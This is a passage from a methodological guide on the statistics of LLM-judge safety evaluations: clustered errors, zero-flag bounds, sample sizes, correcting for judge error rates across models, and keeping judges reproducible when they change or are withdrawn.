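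The adjustment can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, compared with 0.44 from the usual formula. On MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H, the two standard errors were almost equal. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions.

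If every scenario has the same number of runs, researchers can calculate the clustered standard error in a spreadsheet. They find each scenario's flagged rate, take the standard deviation of the 25 rates and divide it by the square root of 25. With so few scenarios, the multiplier for a 95% interval should be about 2.06 instead of 1.96, which widens the margin from 8.7 to 9.2 points.

Paraphrases, translations and jailbreak templates built on the same request also form clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a bootstrap that resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. Researchers should treat the calibration sample the same way, because 100 labelled responses from five scenarios are a weak basis for estimating a false positive rate.

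Repeated runs are still useful when new prompts are hard to write. In one of Miller's examples, where the correlation is one third, two runs per prompt reduce the variance by a third and four runs reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller warns against lowering the model's temperature to reduce variance, because this changes the behaviour under test. For example, a model that breaks the standard in 30% of its runs on some prompt might never do so at temperature zero.

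### The test set or the wider population

Whether 25 scenarios are too few depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a test's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions the test could have contained.

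The margin of error in the agent test depends on whether a claim covers only the 25 scenarios tested or similar scenarios too. For only those 25, the margin is ±2.8 points, and the only uncertainty is how the model would behave in other runs. For scenarios like them, the margin is ±8.7 points. The usual formula applied to 500 responses gives ±3.4 points, which is wrong in both cases. A developer checking whether a patch fixed 25 known failures should use the ±2.8-point margin, while almost any claim that a model is safe requires the ±8.7-point one.

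Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. The mixed model assigns each AI model an overall ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates how much difficulty varies across questions. They applied it to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. The estimates were similar to simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The method requires more assumptions than averaging, so it adds little to a safety paper with one run per prompt. It is more useful for repeated runs of scenarios that vary in difficulty.

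A mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On the first, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On the second, results varied more from run to run.

The same difference matters in safety, where a violation rate of 20% could mean that a model always fails in 5 of 25 scenarios or that it fails one run in five in every scenario. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that developers can target the first kind of failure but not the second. The Princeton researchers run each task five times and recommend reporting the variance for each task as well as the average.

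Adding prompts and runs does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges grade 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Messing projected that using three judges with three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge with one wording. Using five wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only 5% more, at 120 times the cost.

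### When the judge flags nothing

A judge that flags none of 100 responses has a flagged rate of 0%, and the usual standard error is also zero. That does not mean the rate is known exactly. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which a run of 100 responses without a flag would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 2.95%

The rule of three, a common shortcut, gives a one-sided bound of 3/*n*. The upper end of a two-sided exact interval is 3.6%, because the interval leaves only 2.5% of the probability above that end.

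The bound applies to the rate of flags, and the violation rate can be higher if the judge misses violations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" should ask how thorough the methods for detecting them were. For an automatic judge, the TPR measures this. If the judge catches 80% of violations and raises no false alarms, the bound on the violation rate is 2.95% ÷ 0.80, or about 3.7%. Assuming no false alarms is cautious, since any false alarms would lower the bound.

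The TPR is also an estimate. If the 80% came from 16 of 20 labelled violations, its 95% Wilson interval is 58% to 92%, and using the lower end raises the bound to about 5%.

A count of zero flags can also indicate that something is wrong. Model A's judge flags 10% of acceptable responses, so the probability of no flags in 100 responses is about 1 in 38,000. If this happened, the most likely explanations would be a fault in the grading software or an FPR that does not apply to these responses.

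Ruling out rare violations takes many prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the probability that a model produces no harmful outputs in a test even though its true rate is above zero. For a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000, that probability is 73.1% with the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT and 59.4% with the 520 in AdvBench, both public test sets. Reducing the probability below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about 3,750 if the judge misses a fifth of violations. If the true rate is 1% and the judge catches every violation, 299 prompts are enough.

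These calculations assume independent prompts. If the judge flags nothing in 25 scenarios with 20 runs each, you can't estimate the within-scenario correlation from the data, and the clustered standard error is zero. A cautious approach is to count scenarios instead of responses. Zero flagged scenarios out of 25 gives an upper bound of 11.3% on the share of similar scenarios that would produce at least one flag in 20 runs.

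### How many prompts a comparison needs

Before running a comparison, researchers should work out how many prompts it needs. They choose the smallest difference that would matter, the acceptable risk of a false positive (usually 5%) and the power, which is the probability of detecting the difference if it exists (usually 80%). For two models tested on separate prompts, the number of prompts per model is

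*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two flagged rates and *p̄* is their average. With a perfect judge, distinguishing a violation rate of 10% from one of 5% takes about 435 prompts per model. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% on both models, the flagged rates are 18% and 14%, and the comparison takes about 1,320 prompts per model. The judge shrinks the gap from 5 points to 4, which alone increases the number of prompts needed by just over half. Its false alarms also nearly double the variance.

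| True violation rates | Perfect judge | TPR 90%, FPR 2% | TPR 90%, FPR 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 260 | 420 |
| 10% and 5% | 435 | 640 | 1,320 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,320 | 6,510 | 24,400 |

In the last row, lowering the FPR from 10% to 2% would save almost 18,000 prompts per model, so improving the judge is likely to cost less than writing more prompts.

The table gives the number of independent prompts needed. If a study runs each scenario 20 times and responses to the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, it would need about 146 scenarios and 2,900 responses per model to match 435 independent prompts. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes this calculation and a simulation for cases where the two models tend to fail on the same items.

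If the number of prompts is fixed, the same calculation gives the smallest difference the study is likely to detect, and Miller suggests using it to decide whether the evaluation is worth running. With Model A's judge and 500 prompts per model, the study is likely to detect a difference only if the second model's violation rate is at least roughly 8 or 9 points from Model A's. A paper that finds no significant difference should report the smallest difference it was likely to detect, because a study of this size could easily miss a difference of 5 points.

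Researchers also need to plan how many human labels to collect. Feng and colleagues varied the calibration sample from 25 to 100 labels and found that the spread of the estimated TPR and FPR shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, as theory predicts. Halving the uncertainty in these estimates therefore takes four times as many labels, and comparing models requires labels for each model.

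### Comparing models on the same prompts

Researchers usually give every model the same prompts, and the analysis should use this. Some requests are more likely than others to get a harmful response from any model. A paired analysis takes the difference between the two models on each prompt, so differences in difficulty largely cancel. Miller gives its standard error as

SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

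where the correlation is between the two models' verdicts across prompts.

Suppose a second hypothetical model, Model B, answers the same 500 prompts as Model A, and the judge flags 60 of its responses (12%). Model A's flagged rate is 6 percentage points higher. If the two sets of responses are treated as unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference is 1.6 to 10.4 points. But suppose the judge flagged both models on 40 of the prompts, which leaves 50 flagged only for A and 20 only for B. The correlation between the models' results is then 0.47, and the paired 95% interval is 2.8 to 9.2 points.

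Pairing requires no extra data if researchers keep the verdicts for each prompt. Readers can't calculate the paired interval from the two rates alone, so the paper should report the difference with its own interval, or the number of prompts on which the verdicts differed in each direction. If there are several runs per prompt, researchers should compare the models' average results on each prompt and keep related prompts in one cluster.

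Papers that compare many models also need to allow for chance findings. Ten models make 45 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false findings on average if no models differed. Holm's method limits the risk of even one false finding to 5%. It sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 45, the next with 0.05 ÷ 44, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. *evalci* applies either method to every pair.

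A stricter threshold requires more data. Detecting a given difference at a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 45 takes slightly more than twice as many prompts as at 0.05. Researchers can avoid much of this increase by naming a few comparisons in advance, such as each new model against its predecessor, and correcting only for those.

*PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, shows how to report a comparison with few failures. People rated 360 safety cases. One version of the system failed in 6 of 72 cases (8.3%) and the unmodified version in 1 of 72 (1.4%), a difference of 6.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.6 to 15.7). The *p*-value was 0.116 before Holm's correction and 0.579 after it. The paper gives the counts and calls the result hypothesis-generating. A reader who saw only the percentages might have concluded that one version was six times as dangerous.

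### When the judge's errors differ between models

The difference between Models A and B would pass these statistical checks. Its paired *p*-value is about 0.0003, low enough to remain significant after Holm's correction even with 45 comparisons. The conclusion that Model A is less safe could still be wrong, because all the checks assume that the judge makes the same errors on both models.

Suppose that researchers label 100 violations and 100 acceptable responses from each model. The judge catches 90% of the violations from both. It wrongly flags 10% of Model A's acceptable responses but only 2% of Model B's, perhaps because Model A explains its refusals at length and the judge mistakes the explanations for help. Correcting each flagged rate with the model's own error rates gives:

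| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged, out of 500 | 90 | 60 |
| Flagged rate | 18% | 12% |
| TPR | 90% | 90% |
| FPR | 10% | 2% |
| Corrected rate | 10.0% | 11.4% |
| 95% interval | 2.1% to 17.9% | 7.0% to 15.7% |

Model B's rate is now 1.4 points higher. The standard error of this difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 4.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −7.6 to +10.3. The data do not show which model is safer. Pairing helps less than before, narrowing the margin of error only from 9.0 to 8.2 points, because most of the uncertainty now comes from the human labels.

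Reusing Model A's error rates for Model B would have made the comparison worse. Model B's corrected rate would be (0.12 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or 2.5%, and Model A would seem to have four times as many violations. When two models share the same error rates, the FPR cancels out and the corrected difference is the raw gap divided by J, so the 6-point gap here becomes 6 ÷ 0.80, or 7.5 points. The 95% interval, 1.9 to 13.1 points, excludes zero and is narrower than the interval from separate error rates.

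The choice of labels affects the width of the interval as well. With 200 human labels per model and, where a method uses the judge, its verdicts on 500 responses, the margins for the difference without pairing are:

| Method | Margin for the difference |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, 100 labels of each kind per model | ± 9.0 points |
| Human labels alone, 200 random responses per model | ± 6.1 points |
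| PPI++, 200 random responses per model | ± 4.6 points |

PPI++ with human labels on a random sample of each model's responses is therefore the best of these designs for comparing models, but it still could not distinguish Model A from Model B. Even with human labels on every response, detecting a true difference of 1.4 points would take about 8,000 independent prompts per model.

### Fiedler's tests of shared error rates

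Sharing error rates across models is tempting because a paper with ten models would need one calibration sample instead of ten. Fiedler studied what happens when the judge's errors differ between the models, and derived the resulting bias. With violations as the positive class, the error in Model B's corrected rate from using Model A's error rates is

[*θ* × (TPR_B − TPR_A) + (1 − *θ*) × (FPR_B − FPR_A)] ÷ J_A

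where *θ* is Model B's true violation rate. If the estimates for Model B are correct, this is 0.886 × (−0.08) ÷ 0.80, or −8.9 points, which accounts for the whole drop from 11.4% to 2.5%. A difference of 8 points in the TPR would have changed the result by only about 1 point, because few of Model B's responses are violations. Dividing by J means that the same mismatch does more harm when the judge is weak.

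Fiedler proposes two checks before trusting a corrected comparison. The first is whether J is high enough for each model. The second is whether the difference in J between the models (ΔJ), estimated with an interval, is close to zero. An interval that excludes zero is strong evidence that the models do not share error rates.

The second check can miss a problem, as Models A and B show. J is 0.80 for Model A and 0.88 for Model B. With 100 labels of each kind, the interval for ΔJ runs from −0.03 to 0.19, which includes zero even though sharing error rates would shift Model B's violation rate by almost 9 points. Comparing the FPRs directly works better here, because their difference of 8 points has an interval of 1.5 to 14.5, which excludes zero. ΔJ can even be exactly zero when sharing error rates would cause a large error. If the judge's TPR on Model B were 82% and its FPR 2%, J would be 0.80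 for both models, but using Model A's error rates would understate Model B's violation rate by 10 points. Papers should therefore report the differences in TPR and FPR as well as ΔJ.

Fiedler simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points, varying J and ΔJ in turn. With ΔJ fixed at only 0.05, intervals based on shared error rates contained the true gap too rarely even at moderate values of J, and did worse as J fell. With J fixed at 0.3 for one model, the shared correction became more biased as ΔJ increased. When ΔJ reached 0.3, it had a larger bias and worse coverage than the uncorrected gap. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed close to 95% coverage as J varied and remained fairly stable as ΔJ grew.

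Fiedler also compared the methods on the exam answers described earlier, from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, again with Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key, and a third of them served as the calibration sample. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen's answers, to simulate a case where an existing model (Qwen) has labels and a new one (Gemma 3) does not.

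On biology questions, Gemma 3 was more accurate by 4.8 points. All the figures below are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
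| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as shared | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The uncorrected difference already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction made it much larger. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The shared correction assumed that the judge recognised Gemma 3's correct answers as reliably as Qwen's, so it put Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%, when the true figure was 77%. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference, and its interval missed the true value when Mistral Large was the judge.

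Both checks would have shown a problem in biology. J was close to zero for Gemma 3 with Mistral Large, and the interval for ΔJ excluded zero with both judges. The problem was less obvious in mathematics, where both intervals for ΔJ included zero. The models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals for the accuracy difference excluded the true value. PPI++ gave differences of less than 1 point.

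A comparison can also be right by luck. With Mistral Large as the judge, two models scored 72% and 70% on law questions, but their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The judge overstated both by about the same amount, so the uncorrected difference of 2.5 points was almost exactly right. Anyone who checked only the difference would have concluded that the judge worked well.

Fiedler notes that much of the expected saving from sharing error rates across models disappears, because researchers need labels from every model to check whether sharing is justified. The saving can return once a judge has proved stable on a particular set of models. A new model, or a new version of an existing one, still needs its own labels before researchers can assume the same error rates.

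Fiedler's case study concerns accuracy, not safety. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient. Some of their apparent mistakes may have been cases where a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. But the bias formula applies to any yes-or-no judge, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that judge accuracy varied with the model under attack. A safety paper that ranks models by a judge's verdicts needs to show that the judge's errors are similar across those models, or correct for the differences.

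## Fixing the judge so that others can repeat the result

A judge's error rates apply only to the model, prompt and settings used to measure them. If someone later runs the same rubric on a newer model, or changes how the software parses the verdicts, the TPR and FPR in the original paper may no longer hold. Other researchers can regrade the responses in the same way only if the judge is still available and the paper records every part of it that can change a verdict.

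### The judge's specification

| Part | What to record | How a change can alter verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact dated version, or a hash of the weights | Two versions of one model can differ in strictness |
| Provider | Who ran the model, on what software, on which dates | The same weights can give different output on other hardware or at lower numerical precision |
| Prompt and rubric | Full text, with examples and any length limit | A rubric that counts anything short of a clear refusal as a violation flags vague replies that a usable-harm rubric passes |
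| Order of inputs | Position of the rules, the request and the response | Some judges favour an answer because of its position |
| Temperature | The value, or the provider's fixed default | Higher values make borderline verdicts more random |
| Reasoning effort | The setting and any token limit | A judge that reaches the limit returns no verdict |
| Votes | Number of runs and the rule for combining them | If a judge flags a response in 40% of runs, a majority of three flags it 35% of the time, and an "any flag counts" rule 78% |
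| Threshold | The cut-off and the data used to choose it | A lower cut-off catches more violations and raises more false alarms |
| Parser | The code that turns the judge's text into a verdict | A search for "harmful" also matches "not harmful" |
| Errors and refusals to grade | Number of retries and the final default | Counting 20 ungraded responses as violations would move Model A from 18% to 22% |

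A judge's length limit is easy to overlook. Perspective API is a toxicity classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free since 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier scored only the first 501 characters of each text and that its documentation did not mention this. Such a judge could have passed a response that opened with a long refusal and then gave harmful instructions.

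The parser, the software that reads the judge's verdicts, can also distort results badly. In a pilot study for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) found that the parser could not read about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts. Ayyagari later made the judge choose from fixed options. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But their parser recorded an unreadable first verdict as "A", and they did not save the raw text, so they can't tell how much of the rise came from the debate.

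In the same experiments, MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues swapped the two answers. Extra votes added little accuracy because each judge tended to repeat its own mistakes. Taking five votes instead of one raised the accuracy of a small Qwen3 judge only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Lee (2026) found in *MCJudgeBench* that more reasoning made judges more accurate but not always more consistent.

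### A rule alone and inside a longer rubric

A paper should print the whole rubric, because a judge can apply the same rule differently depending on the text around it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton University tested this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), using a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, graded 500 conversations. Each judge checked every rule in a separate call, and also checked all 57 in a single call that required a verdict on each rule and on the whole set.

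Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when the judge checked one rule at a time than when it checked all the rules together. The judges were almost always more lenient when they checked all the rules together. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 called this a violation when it checked only the rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when it checked all the rules together.

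The verdict on the whole set of rules also conflicted with the verdicts on the separate rules, although breaking any one rule should count as violating the set. With two rules, the verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, and with all 57, in 40% to 80%. False alarms in the separate calls could explain some of this rise. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable conversations on each rule, independently, 57 calls would produce at least one false alarm in 68% of acceptable conversations.

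Liao and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so the study can't show whether long rubrics make judges less accurate. But false alarms that add up across rules can't explain the leniency on individual rules. Many of the largest changes concerned style, such as being concise, though some concerned rules at the Model Spec's highest level of authority, such as trying to prevent imminent real-world harm.

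Instructions alone did not reliably make the judges more consistent. Requiring a verdict on every rule made three judges more consistent and two less consistent. Training worked better, reducing the share of conflicting verdicts from 71% to 38% for Gemma 4 31B. Rewriting the rules to state their priorities and exceptions also helped.

Adding a rule to the rubric or changing the model creates a new judge, so researchers need to measure its TPR and FPR again. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* tested 56 rules from a version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude on 5,000 real-world scenarios. For 20 of the rules, the judge models disagreed in more than half of the scenarios.

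### Identical runs at temperature zero

Even a complete specification does not guarantee the same verdicts from a hosted model. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next word, but tiny numerical differences can change which word that is. These differences probably come from how the provider groups requests and which hardware it uses. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, points out that researchers using hosted models control neither, and that some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of zero.

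Flip rates vary greatly between judges. Ayyagari ran four hosted judges ten times each at temperature zero, asking which of two answers was better. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 0.13%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was between 5% and 10%. In Yagubyan's experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

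Lowering the temperature does not remove all of a judge's inconsistencies. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a measure of how often one Qwen3 judge contradicted itself on a pair of answers. It stayed between 0.405 and 0.415 at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9.

Most verdicts that flip between runs are close calls, and many flips cancel out in the total. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5% of its verdicts but picked the same leading models in all ten runs. The noisier Claude Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about half of comparisons between runs. Ayyagari recommends running the judge at least five times and reporting an interval for the flip rate.

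Papers should report how many verdicts changed between runs as well as the spread of the flagged rate. Two runs could each flag 90 of Model A's responses and still give different verdicts on 20 responses. Researchers should also save all verdicts from the original run, because a rerun may not reproduce them.

### Repeatable verdicts and correct conclusions

Another team repeating a study might want to get the same verdicts on the same responses, reach the same conclusion from new responses, or check whether the conclusion is correct. Fixing the judge ensures only that verdicts on the same responses match. New responses introduce sampling error, so a small difference between two models could reverse even with a perfectly stable judge.

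A fixed judge repeats its errors exactly, so other teams can reproduce a result that is wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists reproducibility as a strength of graders written in code and brittleness as a weakness. A keyword judge, for example, raises the same false alarms every time. If Model A's judge never changed, every team that regraded the 500 responses would get 18%, and each repetition would seem to confirm a figure that is 8 points too high.

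A fixed judge can also become less accurate as the style of model responses changes. If longer refusals in Model A's successor raised the judge's false positive rate from 10% to 15%, the flagged rate would rise to 22.5% even if the violation rate stayed the same.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on responses from strong models lost accuracy on responses from weaker ones. But *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, trained its judge on answers from GPT models, and the judge was still 90% accurate on answers from a model family with a different architecture. Because a judge may lose accuracy on a new model's responses, keeping the same judge does not remove the need to label responses from each new model.

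### Judges that changed or disappeared

Nobody can run the original TruthfulQA judge anymore because OpenAI has withdrawn the model it ran on, GPT-3 Curie. *LoFiT* (2024) replaced it with a version of GPT-4, and *TruthFlow* (2025) used GPT-4 with its own prompts. The research institute Ai2 built two replacement judges on an open model, including *truthfulqa info judge llama2 7B*. Scores from these judges are all called TruthfulQA scores, but nobody can check how far they differ from the original judge's.

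Silent changes are harder to deal with because researchers don't know they need to check. In 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used Perspective API to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a test set the same API had scored by September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*). The number of prompts labeled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% decrease, although its counts give 46%.

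Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored stored responses from 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for only about six months. The toxicity rate changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place. Research on reducing toxicity had the same problem. The paper on one method, UDDIA, had copied its competitors' scores from earlier work. When the team rescored all the responses together, UDDIA compared less well with some competitors than its paper had reported.

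Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the Perspective API's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the API. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to check those papers' scores by running it again.

### Open-weight and hosted judges

If the judge has open weights, researchers can archive them, so no company can change or withdraw their copy. They can also publish a hash that identifies the weights, but they still need to record the software and numerical precision.

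Hosted models may be better judges, but their providers decide how long they stay available. OpenAI may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, according to its *Deprecations* page. A judge fine-tuned on OpenAI's platform works only until OpenAI retires the base model, and the company has begun closing the fine-tuning service. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one became unavailable on the platform during the study. Names such as "latest" are also risky because the provider can change which model they refer to.

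To choose between a weaker open-weight judge and a stronger one that its provider could withdraw, researchers can measure the error rates of both and compare the margins of error on the corrected rates. More labels would recover some of the precision lost by choosing the open-weight judge, but they would not let others repeat a result graded by a judge that is no longer available.

Agreement with a hosted judge is weaker evidence of a judge's accuracy than agreement with human labels. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) chose Qwen3-32B as its judge partly because the team could run it locally. Qwen3-32B's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.87 to 0.88 with those of GPT-4.1-mini and the larger Llama-3.3-70B. This supports using the cheaper judge in place of the others, but all three could make the same mistakes.

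If the open-weight judge is accurate enough, researchers should use it for the main result. If only a hosted judge is accurate enough, they should use that, save all its verdicts and also grade the same responses with an archived judge, so that later researchers have a fixed point of comparison.

### Replacing a judge

A long-running series of results will eventually need a new judge, and a higher version number is a poor guide to how the scores will change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared three open-weight judges with their successors on proposals for machine-learning research. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially built test set, but the difference was small and uncertain on the main set. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one.

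Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 test calls before switching judges. If the scores have shifted but the items are still in the same order, researchers can recalibrate. If the order has changed, they need to rescore the items. If the new judge gives almost everything the same score, they should not use it. The thresholds for these decisions are provisional, because Zhang and Yang settled on them after collecting much of their data and then tested them on only two more pairs of judges.

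When researchers change a safety judge that returns yes or no, they should grade the stored responses with both the old and new judges, publish a table of the changed verdicts, and have people label a sample. They should then either restate the old results or start a new series.

Suppose that Model A's judge gets a successor. The model and its 500 responses stay the same, but the new judge flags 65 responses instead of 90:

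| | New judge flags | New judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge flags | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Old judge does not flag | 5 | 405 | 410 |
| Total | 65 | 435 | 500 |

The flagged rate falls from 18% to 13%. A reader who saw these figures in two papers and treated them as independent samples would calculate a drop of 5 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 9.5) and might conclude that the model had become safer.

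The judges disagree on 35 responses. Running each judge twice shows how much of this could be noise. People then label the 35, mixed with other responses so that the labellers can't guess the verdicts. Of the 30 that lost their flag, they label 26 as acceptable and 4 as violations. Of the 5 that gained a flag, they label 3 as acceptable and 2 as violations. The new judge is therefore right on 28 of the 35 and the old judge on 7.

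These labels show which judge makes fewer mistakes on this set, because the judges are either both right or both wrong on each of the other 465 responses. The labels don't give either judge's TPR or FPR, since both judges may have missed the same violations.

To measure the new error rates, researchers can run the new judge on the existing calibration sample of 100 violations and 100 acceptable responses. They can reuse the human labels, but they need a newly labelled sample if the developers tuned the new judge on this one. If the new judge flags 86 of the violations and 5 of the acceptable responses, the corrected rate is (0.13 − 0.05) ÷ (0.86 − 0.05), or 9.9% (95% interval 3.8% to 15.9%), close to the 10.0% estimated with the old judge.

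If researchers have stored responses from every earlier model, they can regrade them all and report the new figures beside the old ones. If some responses are missing, they should start a new series and mark the break. They shouldn't multiply the old rates by 13/18 to convert them. With the same error rates, the old judge would flag 34% of responses from a model with a 30% violation rate, and the new judge would flag 29%, but the conversion would give 25%.

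Hosted judges may also change without notice, so researchers should regrade a fixed set of labelled responses each time they use one. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that the responses and labels in such a set stay the same, so any shift in the verdicts must come from the judge. In practice, the shift must also exceed the usual variation between runs to show that the judge has changed. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that maintainers of public benchmarks rescore a control set whenever they add a model, and rescore all earlier models if the control scores have changed.

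### What to release when responses are hazardous

Regrading requires the original responses, but a team may be unable to publish instructions for a weapon or prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. It can still publish a file with one row per response. Each row should give identifiers for the item and its scenario, the model, and the run number. It should also record every verdict or score, whether the parser worked, any human labels, and how the response entered the calibration sample. Readers can then recalculate the flagged rate, the corrected rate and their intervals without seeing any harmful text.

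Before the Perspective API shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues similarly released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, with record identifiers but not the texts. Anyone who wants a text has to get it from the original dataset, and some may no longer be available. In a safety evaluation, the research team may hold the only copy of the responses, so it needs to keep them safe.

Each row should also include a hash of the response, a short string that a program calculates from the text. Changing one character changes the hash, so someone with access to the logs can check that they match the public file. Plain hashes can reveal predictable responses, because anyone can hash a stock refusal and look for a match. The team can prevent this by adding a different secret random string to each response before hashing it, and should keep those strings with the logs so that the hashes can still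 be checked.

The team should give approved researchers controlled access to the full logs so that they can regrade the responses. The logs should contain the prompts, the responses and the judge's raw output, which may quote harmful passages. If the judge's prompt includes hazardous examples, the team can publish the rubric without them and keep the complete version in the logs. The paper should say who holds the logs, how to apply for access and how long the team will keep them.

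## Sensitivity analyses, and what belongs in the main text

A fixed judge lets other researchers repeat a result, but the original team could often have justified a different judge, rubric or threshold. In a sensitivity analysis, researchers recalculate the result under those other choices to see whether the conclusion holds. This can produce dozens of extra results, so authors have to decide which ones readers need in the main text.

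### Which choices to vary

Six analyses are worth running in most safety papers:

| Analysis | What it can show | New judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from another model family | Whether the result depends on one family's habits, such as leniency towards its own responses | Yes |
| Reworded rubric with the same meaning | Whether incidental wording moves the rate | Yes |
| Repeated grading with nothing changed | How much of any other change is noise | Yes |
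| Another threshold, for a judge that returns scores | Whether borderline scores decide the result | No |
| Stricter or looser human standard | Whether the claim holds for usable harm as well as willingness | No |
| Other handling of unreadable verdicts | Whether ungraded responses could change the result | No |

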